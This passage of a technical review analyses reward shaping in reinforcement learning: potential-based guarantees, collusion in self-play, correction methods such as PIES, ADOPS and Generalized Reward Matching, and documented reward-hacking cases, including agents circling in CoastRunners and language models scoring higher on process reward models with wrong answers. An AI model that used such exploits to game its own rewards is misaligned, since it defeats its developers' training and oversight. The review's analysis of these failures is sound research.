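With the bonus, farming together forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 to each player. A player who finishes instead gets only 1, so mutual farming is an equilibrium. The original equilibrium still exists, because farming against a player who finishes loses the game. As in the single-learner waiting example, the new equilibrium appears once the bonus exceeds 1 − γ = 0.01.

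When both players farm, nobody wins, so their average terminal reward is 0, the same as when both finish. But an outside opponent who chooses Finish beats the farming agent immediately, so the farming agent's exploitability is 1, the highest possible.

Whether learners would reach this equilibrium depends on how often the opponent finishes. Suppose the opponent finishes with the same probability p at each step, and let q = 1 − p. Finishing is worth q on average. If both choices are equally good, continuing the game is also worth q, and the value of farming is

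−p + q(0.02 + 0.99q).

Setting this equal to q gives 0.99q² + 0.02q = 1, so q is about 0.995. Farming is therefore the better reply only if the opponent finishes less than about 0.5% of the time. Two agents that start by choosing at random would learn to finish. But beginners on a full-size Generals.io map almost never end a game, so they start much closer to the conditions in which farming is better.

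Designers can remove this equilibrium by subtracting the opponent's bonus from each player's reward. Mutual farming then gives 0.02 − 0.02 = 0 per step, and the game is the same as it was without a bonus. OpenAI Five used a correction of this kind. The subtraction makes a two-player game zero-sum again, which rules out all collusion because no arrangement can leave both players better off.

### A zero-sum bonus that changes the best strategy

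A zero-sum bonus can still reward the wrong strategy. Suppose each player chooses once between Build and Harass. A player who builds against a harasser wins 60% of the time, for an expected outcome of +0.2, and the harasser gets −0.2. If both make the same choice, each gets 0 on average. Build is *dominant*, meaning it is better whatever the opponent does.

The table lists one player's expected reward without a bonus for harassing, then with a bonus of 0.3, and finally with the opponent's bonus subtracted.

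| Own choice, opponent's choice | Terminal reward | With own bonus | Minus the opponent's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, Build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harass, Build | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Build, Harass | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Harass, Harass | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the last column, the two players' rewards always add up to zero. Harass is nevertheless dominant, because it gives 0.1 instead of 0 against Build, and 0 instead of −0.1 against Harass. An agent that learns this game perfectly will always harass. It wins 50% of its games against itself but only 40% against a player who builds, and its exploitability is 0.2.

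The correction, which subtracts the opponent's bonus, doesn't change the agent's choice. That bonus depends only on what the opponent does, so subtracting it lowers the reward for both of the agent's options by the same amount, and harassing stays better by 0.1 against either opponent. Garrido-Merchán uses this fact in a proof about teams, where subtracting a term that doesn't depend on an agent's own action leaves the equilibria unchanged. In Finish/Farm, by contrast, a player collected the bonus only if both players farmed, so the amount subtracted did depend on the player's own choice. Since the correction can't make Build dominant again here, the designer has to reduce the bonus to less than 0.2.

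In longer games, a player's moves affect the opponent's later opportunities, so the correction can also create a new incentive to prevent the opponent from collecting bonuses. Doing so may or may not help the player win.

### A potential that measures the lead

A potential can avoid both problems. Let player 1's potential be its lead over the opponent, such as 0.01 times its own land minus the opponent's, with a potential of zero for finished games. Player 2's lead is the negative of player 1's, so Φ₂ = −Φ₁. On every move, the two shaping rewards add up to

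F₁ + F₂ = γ[Φ₁(s′) + Φ₂(s′)] − [Φ₁(s) + Φ₂(s)] = 0.

The shaping is therefore zero-sum at every step, and because it comes from a potential, it also telescopes.

In Build/Harass, for example, suppose a player who harasses a builder gains a lead with a potential of 0.3, and the game ends one step later. The harasser receives 0.3γ when it takes the lead. At the end of the game it loses 0.3, which is worth −0.3γ at the time of the original choice. The two payments cancel, so Build keeps its advantage of 0.2.

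Potential-based shaping doesn't have to be zero-sum to preserve the equilibria. In Finish/Farm, the potential of −2 from the waiting example also works if both players have it while the game is running. Each player receives an extra 2 when the game ends, whether it wins or loses, so defecting is worth 3 while farming forever is worth 2, and the collusive equilibrium disappears. Zero-sum rewards are still useful because some learning methods, including Littman's minimax method, assume one player's gain is always the other's loss.

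Subtracting the opponent's bonus sometimes produces a potential-based term by accident. For example, one bonus from the first section rewards only gains in the land lead. After the subtraction, player 1 gets +3 when its lead rises by 3 and −3 when it falls by 3, because the fall is a gain for player 2. The result is a reward for every change in the lead, which is a potential-based term except that it lacks the discount factor.

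A bonus for each captured cell does not simplify in this way. If player 1 captures a neutral cell and player 2 then takes it, player 1's corrected total is 1 − 1 = 0. If player 2 captures the neutral cell directly, player 1's total is −1. Player 2 owns the cell in both cases, so who owns which cells does not determine the total.

### Preserving the order of outcomes

Potential-based shaping adds a constant to every return. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) set a looser requirement, which allows a program to replace the original reward with one it learns. They call two reward functions *total-order equivalent* if both rank every pair of trajectories in the same order, including ties. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode.

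Their proof again holds the other players' policies fixed. If nothing in the game is random, each policy of the remaining player produces a single trajectory, and the best response is the policy whose trajectory ranks highest. Two rewards that rank trajectories the same way therefore have the same best responses. If this is true for every player and all opposing policies, the equilibria are the same too.

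The theorem assumes deterministic transitions, and its proof also requires the other players to act deterministically, although the paper defines policies as random. This excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which the equilibrium depends on random play. When outcomes are random, ranking them isn't enough, because a player also has to weigh how much better one is than another. Suppose a win, a draw and a loss are worth 1, 0 and −1, and a learned reward changes these values to 3, 0 and −1, keeping the same order. An attack that wins 40% of the time and loses 60% has an expected terminal reward of −0.2, worse than a safe draw. Under the learned reward, it is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 = 0.6, better than a draw.

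If every game ends in a win or a loss and there is no discounting, only two terminal returns are possible. Since order equivalence preserves ties, all wins must have the same shaped total, and so must all losses. This condition preserves best responses even with random play, because the expected reward depends only on the probability of winning, but it is nearly as strict as telescoping. Giving every win a higher total than every loss would not be enough to preserve best responses. For example, if losses are worth −1, narrow wins 1 and crushing wins 3, a policy that wins 90% of its games, all narrowly, averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while a policy that wins only 60%, all crushingly, averages 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4.

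The guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the rewards that the ARMS method learns. ARMS trains a neural network on pairs of short trajectory segments and penalizes the network for ranking them differently from the original reward. This encourages the network to keep the original ranking but can't ensure that it does so for every trajectory. In most of the experiments, the segments covered 16 steps while the original reward arrived only every 20 steps, so some segments contained no reward to compare.

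Abboud and Gal tested the method on a cooperative task in which 8, 16 or 32 agents walk to a series of goals on a grid without blocking each other. In the harder settings, their agents collected more of the original reward than agents with potential-based shaping. With too little exploration, some agents got stuck stepping back and forth to earn a small reward on every other move, so even a reward that ranks policies correctly can't guarantee that learning will find the best one.

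### Does a damage reward match the win rate?

*FightLadder* (2024) introduced a benchmark for agents that learn fighting games such as Street Fighter. The standard algorithms learned poorly from wins and losses alone, so its developers added a training reward based on damage. They state that this reward "is chosen to coincide with the win rate". Ding repeats the claim in his 2026 thesis. It means that if policy A beats policy B, A will also have the higher expected reward in their match. Ding gives no proof, but he does give the formula. At each step, the reward is proportional to

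λ × (damage dealt) − (damage received),

with an added bonus or penalty at the end of the game. The weight λ is 3 by default in three of the games and 1 in the other two.

The Build/Harass example shows that the claim would not be enough even if it were true. Suppose the designer treats the 0.3 for harassing as a reward for damage and does not subtract the opponent's bonus. When Build meets Harass, the builder wins more often and earns more, 0.2 against 0.1. The claim holds, yet Harass is still dominant, so a perfect learner would choose the policy that wins less often. This happens because the claim is about two players in the same match, while a learner compares its own options against the same opponent. If the designer does subtract the opponent's bonus, the claim fails, because the builder gets −0.1 and the harasser 0.1.

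In a symmetric zero-sum game, the claim would imply that the same policy still comes out ahead in each pairing, so a policy that nobody beats on average would remain unbeaten. But an equilibrium that mixes several strategies could still change. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, a win with rock is worth 2 and costs the loser 2, while other wins are still worth 1. Each move still beats the same move as before, but the equilibrium changes to playing paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. In the original game, an opponent who always plays scissors wins an average of 0.25 per round against this policy.

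Damage rewards can also favour the fighter that wins less often. With λ = 1 and no discounting, they add up to the difference in remaining hit points at the end. Suppose both fighters start with 100 hit points, and one wins 60% of the rounds with 10 hit points left and loses the other 40% without landing a blow. Its average damage reward is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, and its opponent's is +34. In Ding's formula, the winner's bonus grows with its remaining hit points, which favours the opponent further. A large fixed reward for winning could correct the order. Even without the part that depends on hit points, it would have to exceed 170 hit points, because the better fighter wins only 20 percentage points more of the rounds and 0.2 × 170 = 34.

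With λ = 3, the game is no longer zero-sum. When two fighters exchange blows of 10 hit points each, both receive 3 × 10 − 10 = 20, so both get more reward from a more aggressive fight. They can't do this indefinitely, as is possible in Finish/Farm, because each blow brings the end of the round closer. Ding presents λ as a way for users to control how aggressive the agent is. But if changing λ changes the best policy, maximizing the reward can't also maximize the win rate at every setting, unless the different styles win equally often.

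## Methods that convert an arbitrary bonus into one that preserves the optimum

A potential assigns a number to each state, but designers often want to reward an action or something about the history of play. In Generals.io, for example, a designer might want to reward attacking an adjacent enemy army whenever it is smaller. A bonus for exploring should be larger on the first visit to a place than on the tenth, so it depends on where the agent has already been. Researchers call such exploration bonuses *intrinsic motivation*. These bonuses can change the optimal policy, because an agent may keep looking for novelty instead of winning.

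In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) require a conversion method to accept any bonus, leave the optimal policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the bonus is helpful. Several methods meet the first two requirements, at least in theory, but meeting the third as well has proved harder.

### Potentials that change during training

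The mildest extension is the time-dependent shaping described earlier, which Devlin and Kudenko introduced in 2012. It still assigns each state a potential, but the potential can change during training, for example in response to human feedback or the agent's own experience. The shaping terms cancel only if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same value that was added when it arrived.

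Bahrpeyma points out that fading the shaping out by multiplying the whole shaping term by a shrinking weight w breaks the cancellation. To preserve the cancellation, the designer has to put the weight inside the potential, which gives γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s).

He also warns about a problem with stored experience. Many algorithms keep past moves in a *replay buffer* and learn from each one repeatedly, but the potential may change in the meantime. Suppose there is no discounting, and the agent moves from state A to state B and back while A has potential 0 and B has potential 1. Later training raises A's potential to 2 and B's to 3. The program can compute the shaping rewards for the stored moves in three ways.

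| Potentials used | A → B | B → A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| New value on arrival, old value on departure | 3 − 0 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 |
| New values for both | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |

Updating only the arrival value makes the loop profitable, so the guarantee no longer applies. Updating both values restores the cancellation, but the learner then faces a series of different shaping problems, in which the optimal policy stays the same while the Q-values it is trying to learn keep changing. Storing the original potentials doesn't solve this, because a batch of stored moves mixes potentials from many stages of training. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which option works best. A 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko learns its potential from the preferences of a vision-language model and recomputes stored rewards. Bahrpeyma leaves open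 whether the guarantee holds for this method, because the published description doesn't make clear which values it updates.

### Turning advice into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to convert any bonus into a changing potential. Their method, *dynamic potential-based advice*, gives a potential to each pair of state and action, so the shaping term is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. While the agent trains, the program also learns a potential that on average satisfies

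Φ(s, a) = −bonus + γΦ(s′, a′).

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = bonus, so once the potential is accurate, the shaping term equals the bonus the designer wanted. The agent then trains on the terminal reward plus the original bonus, and any harmful incentive remains.

Harutyunyan and colleagues made an error about how to recover the optimal policy. From any point in an episode, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s, a), which now depends on the action, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each Q-value before it compares actions. They argued that the agent needed to add back only the initial potential, which they set to zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is correct only for the first action the agent ever takes. After that, the agent must add back the current potential.

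In the earlier waiting example, with a bonus of 0.02, waiting forever was worth 2 and winning immediately was worth 1. While the agent keeps waiting, the potential of waiting settles at −2 and the potential of winning is 0. Adding the potentials back changes the two values to 0 and 1, so the agent wins. Without that step it waits, because the potential of −2 now applies only to waiting rather than to the whole position, as it did before.

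Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a 2-by-2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an adviser who rewarded moves away from it. Over 50 runs, agents that added back the current potential converged to the optimal policy, while agents using the original method did not, even with more exploration. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents without any advice. Rewarding a move makes its potential more negative over time, and the Q-values still reflect older, less negative potentials. Adding back the latest potential therefore subtracts too much from the Q-values and discourages the moves that the adviser recommends.

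Their replacement, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns Q-values from the original reward and a separate set of values from the advice. It chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the two, and the weight on the advice falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that, the agent acts only on the original Q-values, so it can still reach the optimal policy if enough training remains.

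PIES found the optimal policy on the small grid despite the bad advice, and good advice sped up learning on a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task. But on the small grid, the team tuned the fading to the quality of the advice, using 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't tune the fading this way in advance.

### Using the agent's own value estimate

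The ideal potential of a state is its true value, which nobody knows before training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimate instead. Its potential is Φ(s) = ηV(s), where V(s) is the highest Q-value in state s and η sets the strength of the shaping.

This potential changes with every update, so convergence needs its own proof. The proof shows that each update to a full table of Q-values multiplies the largest difference between any two tables by at most |η| + γ|1 + η|. If this factor is below 1, repeated updates converge to a single solution. For positive η, that requires η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). In the solution, every Q-value in a state s is lower than its unshaped counterpart by ηV₀(s)/(1 + η), where V₀ is the true optimal value. This amount is the same for all actions in the state, so their ranking doesn't change.

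At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the proof covers positive values of η only up to about 0.005. The Atari tests used the same γ with η between 0.5 and 10. At those settings, the solution would still rank the actions correctly, but the proof does not show that training reaches it. In a small grid world with γ = 0.8, learning worked best with η at about three times the proven limit and needed roughly 20% fewer updates, so the limit seems lower than necessary.

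Across 40 Atari games, the method raised the median score from 45% to 60% of human level. With the best η for each game, scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6. These per-game figures are probably optimistic, because Adamczyk and colleagues chose the best of six η values using the same five runs per setting that they reported. On a simulated humanoid, they found no significant improvement.

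Part of the gain may also have a simpler explanation. In the most basic form of value learning, with learning rate α, the shaped update is

α[r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − (1 + η)V(s)] = α(1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)].

This update is the same as that of an unshaped learner whose learning rate is 1 + η times as high and whose rewards are divided by 1 + η. The Atari agents learned Q-values with a neural network, for which the equivalence has an extra term. But they used the same learning rate at every η, so the results don't separate the benefit of shaping from the benefit of faster updates.

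### Paying a bonus and taking it back

*Generalized Reward Matching* handles bonuses that depend on history by deducting each one later. If the agent receives a bonus F at step i, the program subtracts γⁱ⁻ᵗF at some later step t. Discounting multiplies this deduction by γᵗ, giving γⁱF, which equals the discounted bonus. The program may spread the deduction over several steps, as long as it cancels the whole bonus before the episode ends.

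Forbes and colleagues make two main assumptions, that episodes end and that a bonus doesn't depend on actions the agent takes afterwards. Under these assumptions, the deductions still to come for past bonuses are the same whichever action the agent takes next, and each future bonus and its deduction cancel out. The total shaping reward from that moment on therefore doesn't depend on the agent's choice, as in potential-based shaping.

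An earlier version, *potential-based intrinsic motivation*, makes all deductions on the last step, so they can become very large in long games. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 received 2,000 steps before the end would require a deduction of about 5 million. If the deduction comes after 10 steps, it is only 0.011. But a short delay leaves less time for the bonus to influence learning. Once the agent can predict the deduction, the bonus gives it no reason to prefer one action over another.

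### Trimming only the harmful part

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping* (ADOPS) drops the requirement that all actions earn the same shaping total. It uses the looser condition described earlier, in which an action that was worse than the best one has to stay worse. Let V_E be the terminal return from playing optimally, Q_E the terminal return after taking a given action and then playing optimally, and V_I the most bonus reward available under optimal play. For a worse action, the ideal version of ADOPS reduces the bonus F until

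F + γV_I(s′) − V_I(s) < V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a).

The left side is the bonus gained by taking the worse action, and the right side is the terminal return lost. If an optimal action earns too little bonus to stay tied with the other optimal actions, the method raises its bonus.

In the waiting example, waiting one step loses 0.01 in terminal return, and both V_I terms are zero because the optimal policy never collects a bonus. ADOPS therefore cuts the bonus of 0.02 to just below 0.01. It would leave a bonus of 0.005 unchanged, whereas Generalized Reward Matching would deduct it in full.

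The ideal version of ADOPS needs the optimal values, which the agent is still trying to learn, so in practice ADOPS uses estimates of the terminal and bonus returns under the agent's current policy. Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantee then also assumes that training settles on a stable policy. The estimates are least accurate early in training, when the agent has seen few terminal rewards, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a variant that introduces the correction gradually.

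They compared the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents rarely score without a bonus for exploring. The bonus came from *random network distillation*, which measures how unfamiliar a scene is by how badly one neural network predicts the output of another, fixed network. They ran most methods 20 times, Generalized Reward Matching 10 times, and the version with a final deduction only once.

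- The version with a final deduction never scored, because the huge last reward disrupted learning.
- Generalized Reward Matching did significantly worse than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031 for its two variants).
- PIES did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered.
- All three versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than the uncorrected bonus. Only the phased-in version had a reported significant advantage (p = 0.038).

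ADOPS clearly outperformed PIES, with p-values below 0.0001 for all three versions. Its advantage over the uncorrected bonus is much less certain, since one result at p = 0.038 among three versions could easily be chance. The experiment measured scores, which can't confirm that the optimal policy stayed the same in a game this large.

### Step-by-step rewards for language models

Developers face a similar choice of rewards when they train language models to solve problems step by step. A program can check whether the final answer is correct, but that gives only one reward per response, so developers often add a *process reward model*, a second model that scores each line of reasoning. If each good line earns 1 point and a correct answer earns 1 more, a wrong answer with ten plausible lines gets 10 points, while a correct answer with three gets 4.

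In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) looked for this incentive in about 84,000 recorded responses to 5,750 prompts. Each line had a score of 1 or −1. For every prompt, they checked whether the responses with the highest total reward were the ones with correct answers. The table gives the share of all responses in each category, including results for Delta, an earlier correction method.

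| Reward | Correct, highest total | Correct, lower total | Wrong, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plus line scores | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Generalized Reward Matching | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

With the original scores, most correct responses earned less than some other response to the same prompt. The new version of Generalized Reward Matching subtracts a response's average line score from the score of each line. The adjusted scores add up to zero, so only the final answer affects the total. The new version of ADOPS compares the totals of finished responses. It needs no value estimates because the text so far depends only on the lines the model has chosen.

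The methods guarantee the zeros in the last two rows, so those zeros only confirm the arithmetic. The informative result is how often the original scores reward the wrong response. Forbes and colleagues analysed existing responses and trained no model, so they show that the incentive exists but not how strongly a model would respond to it.

Subtracting the average can also favour wrong answers in algorithms that credit each line only with the rewards from that line onwards. Suppose the first three lines of a four-line response each score 1. If the last line also scores 1, all four adjusted scores are 0. If it scores −1, the average is 0.5, so the last line's adjusted score is −1.5 and the other three get 0.5 each. The adjusted scores sum to zero in both cases, but the last line's credit excludes the earlier lines. A high-scoring last line with a wrong answer therefore gets a credit of 0,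 while a low-scoring one with a correct answer gets −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. The guarantee therefore requires crediting every line with the reward for the whole response.

### What self-play does to the guarantees

All the training experiments described in this section used a single learner, so the conclusions about self-play are mostly inferences from the proofs. The exception is shaping with a changing potential, which also preserves the Nash equilibria of games, according to Bahrpeyma's account of Devlin and Kudenko's result.

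Generalized Reward Matching should also carry over to self-play, because its deductions cancel the bonuses in every episode, whatever the opponent does. This depends on when the program makes the deductions. In the Finish/Farm game, two players who farm forever never reach a last step, so a deduction made at the end of the game would never happen. Making each deduction after a fixed delay, or cutting the game off, would remove the incentive to farm.

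Methods that use value estimates are more vulnerable to changes in the opponent, because those estimates depend on the current opponent. In bootstrapped shaping, a poor estimate is still a valid potential, so the best responses stay the same if the program pairs the values correctly. But the convergence proof assumes a fixed environment, and a changing opponent violates that assumption.

ADOPS needs accurate value estimates to preserve even the best response. Suppose rushing is worth 0.5 against a careless opponent and building up an economy is worth 0.1, plus a bonus of 0.3. Building totals 0.4, which is less than rushing, so ADOPS doesn't change the bonus. The opponent then learns to defend, and the value of rushing falls to 0.2. The bonus now has to be less than 0.1, but until the estimates reflect the change, building still appears to be worth 0.4 and the agent prefers it to rushing,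 the better option.

Small errors also matter when the equilibrium requires random play, because the actions it mixes must have exactly equal expected rewards. If the correction in rock-paper-scissors leaves both players a bonus of 0.1 for choosing rock, the equilibrium shifts to about 33% rock, 37% paper and 30% scissors. An opponent who always plays paper would win about 0.03 per round on average against that policy.

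## How a learner comes to over-optimise a shaping term

The proofs so far compare optimal policies, but training often produces a policy that is far from optimal. An agent may get stuck in a loop that gives it less reward than winning would. The outcome depends largely on what the agent tries early and how soon each kind of reward arrives.

### Three early cases

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their shaping term rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so the agent learned to ride in circles. If such a bonus is proportional to the distance gained, the agent earns reward on half of every lap and loses none on the other half. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the circle is 40 metres across. Without discounting,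 25 laps earn as much shaping reward as the whole ride to the goal, and the agent can keep circling after that. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to the goal. Adamczyk and colleagues cite their work as an early attempt at shaping that changed the optimal policy in unpredictable and negative ways.

Ng, Harada and Russell reported the case of the robot footballer mentioned earlier, whose bonus for touching the ball had the same flaw. Moving away from the ball and back is a loop that earns a positive total bonus, so the bonus cannot come from a potential. Their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, traces well-known "bugs" of this kind to shaping terms that are not potential-based. Retellings of the bicycle and football cases usually describe the behaviour without giving scores, so they show that farming happens but not how much it harms performance.

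*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after it knocked them over, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

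OpenAI adds that the agent scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally, so the policy with the most points can't be one that simply finishes the race. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. However, the agent trained on the points alone and got nothing extra for finishing, so the case doesn't show whether a reward for finishing would have kept it on the course.

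### Bonuses that repeat

In all three cases, the agent could collect the same bonus again soon afterwards. This makes farming easy to learn, because every small improvement increases the reward. Suppose an agent that has just collected a bonus returns for another with probability q, and otherwise leaves for good. On average it collects

q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q)

more bonuses. That is 1 more at q = 0.5, 9 more at q = 0.9 and 99 more at q = 0.99. A beginner that circles back by accident earns slightly more than one that doesn't, so training raises q, and each further increase adds more reward than the last.

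Learning to win from the terminal reward alone is rarely this gradual, because almost winning earns nothing extra. A bonus available only once per game, such as one for the first capture of each castle, limits how much the agent can gain from farming.

### Longer games

A bonus on every turn makes long games worth more than short ones. Parr's slides describe a version of the bicycle problem that rewards balancing instead of progress. These rewards can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to keep riding in circles.

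Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) report an even simpler way to prolong a game in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river, they rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that stopped the plane at the beginning of the level while the simulation continued. Pan and colleagues also cite a Pong agent that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 on a reward learned from human feedback. It kept hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

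Designers may penalise every turn to make an agent hurry, but the penalty can make a quick loss better than a slow win. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, each turn subtracts 0.01, and there is no discounting. A win after 200 turns is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, the same as losing immediately, so an agent that needs more than 200 turns to win would do better to lose at once.

### Rewards that arrive sooner

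Discounting gives nearby bonuses an advantage over distant wins. The delay threshold of 1 − γ derived earlier applies to an agent that can win on its next move, but a beginner usually starts much further away. If the agent needs d more turns to reach that position and collects no bonuses on the way, the win is worth γᵈ. Collecting a bonus c on every turn forever is worth c/(1 − γ). Farming is therefore better when

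d > ln(c/(1 − γ))/ln γ.

The table shows how far from the win an agent has to be for farming to become the better choice.

| Bonus per turn | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 458 turns | 2,301 turns |
| 0.0005 | 298 turns | 693 turns |
| 0.005 | 69 turns | Any distance |

Raising γ helps when the bonus is small, because distant wins keep more of their value. But raising γ makes a bonus of 0.005 more harmful, because the value of farming it forever rises from 0.5 to 5, faster than the value of distant wins. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists discounting as a source of misalignment separate from shaping.

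With a bonus of 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the best policy depends on how far from victory the agent starts. It should attack if it is 50 turns away, but if it is 100 turns away it should keep farming the bonus and never get close enough for attacking to become the better choice.

### Learning before the first win

In the cases so far, farming could be the best policy under the shaped reward. A learner can also end up farming when winning is still optimal, because it learns from the bonus long before it learns from the result.

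Suppose an untrained agent wins one game in 1,000, and an opening move doubles its chances to one in 500. Wins are so rare that detecting the improvement with reasonable confidence takes about 12,000 games with the move and 12,000 without it. If a different move always earns a bonus of 0.01, the agent receives that bonus the first time it plays the move. Until the agent wins, the bonus may be the only difference in reward between games, so even a tiny bonus can determine what it learns. Many training programs also rescale the learning signal to a standard size, which can make a small bonus about as influential as a large one at this stage.

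Learning from the bonus then affects the agent's chances of ever seeing a win. Suppose the agent must attack ten times in a row to win, and each time it can farm instead. An agent that chooses at random wins one game in 1,024. If the bonus has taught it to farm 70% of the time, it wins one game in about 170,000. At 90%, it wins one game in 10 billion. The terminal reward for winning may be large enough to meet the exact condition for leaving the optimal policy unchanged, but the agent almost never receives it.

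Pan and colleagues cite a possible example of such a trap. Toromanoff and colleagues reported in 2019 that agents in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist kept repeating a loop that gave them a small reward, although they would have earned more by playing differently.

An agent can fall into this trap even with potential-based shaping, as Devlin and Kudenko showed with a misleading potential in a coordination game. The easier starting positions that Straka and colleagues used in Generals.io address the problem by letting the agent win before it settles into habits that prevent winning.

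### More capable agents

Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents are more likely to exploit a flawed reward. They wrote nine such rewards, called *proxies*, for four simulated tasks: traffic control, an epidemic, insulin treatment and Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward. Their largest neural networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as their smallest, depending on the task. Five of the nine proxies led to a policy with low true reward, and in four of these cases the true reward dropped abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

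In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars that were trying to join a busy highway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which briefly slowed the other traffic. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it also raised the average journey time, because the stopped cars never arrived.

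Pan and colleagues applied a common check to their proxies, measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward across 30 runs of each policy they examined. The correlation was positive in most tasks, including some in which training on the proxy reduced the true reward. It was also lower in trained agents than in agents from the first 1% of training. In Generals.io, a correlation between land lead and winning in recorded games is therefore weak evidence that a land bonus is safe, because an agent trained on the bonus may play very differently from the players in those games.

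These results probably overstate the risk from a small shaping term, because the proxies replaced the true reward instead of being added to it. The count of five also depends on which reward one treats as the true one. In the insulin task, the proxy measured the patient's health risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, so many patients might prefer the agent that Pan and colleagues classify as misaligned.

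The count could also have been higher. When Pan and colleagues varied network size, they listed as harmless a Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement. But in a separate test of this kind of proxy, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

### Why the terminal reward rises and then falls

This rise and fall is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation.

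Suppose an agent starts idle and can spend its turns attacking or farming. Its terminal reward is the share of turns it spends attacking, and its shaping reward is twice the share it spends farming. Under steepest ascent on the sum of the two rewards, the agent adds two farming turns for every attacking turn. Once no idle turns are left, it can earn more only by replacing attacks with farming.

| Stage | Attacking | Farming | Terminal reward | Shaped reward |
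|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| No idle turns left | 33% | 67% | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0 | 2 |

If the bonus is 0.5 instead of 2, the agent is attacking on 67% of turns and farming on 33% when it runs out of idle turns. It then replaces farming with attacks until it attacks every turn. The final policy switches from all attacking to all farming as the bonus passes 1.

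To generalize this, Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later turns counting for less. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a shape with flat sides. Training moves in a straight line until it reaches a side and then continues along it, and the true reward may start to fall at each change of direction. They measure the difference between two rewards as an angle, after removing any part that comes from a potential, so only the part of a shaping term that doesn't telescope contributes to the angle.

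To find out how common such falls are, they generated thousands of small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew a true reward at random and created proxies by mixing it with a second random reward in different proportions. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward first rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy more strongly. The falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward.

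The falls were also slightly smaller at lower discount factors, although the discount factor explained only about 1% of the variation. This is compatible with the effect of discounting described above, because the effect of γ depends on the reward. In the table of farming distances, a lower γ made the bonus of 0.005 less harmful but the smaller bonuses more harmful.

The 19.3% depends on how Karwowski and colleagues generated the rewards, and it includes falls of any size, so it is not the probability that a designer's bonus will fail. They calculated the policies from complete knowledge of each environment, so no agent could get stuck because it had never seen a win. They note that Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in language models trained on a learned reward. It was less pronounced when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

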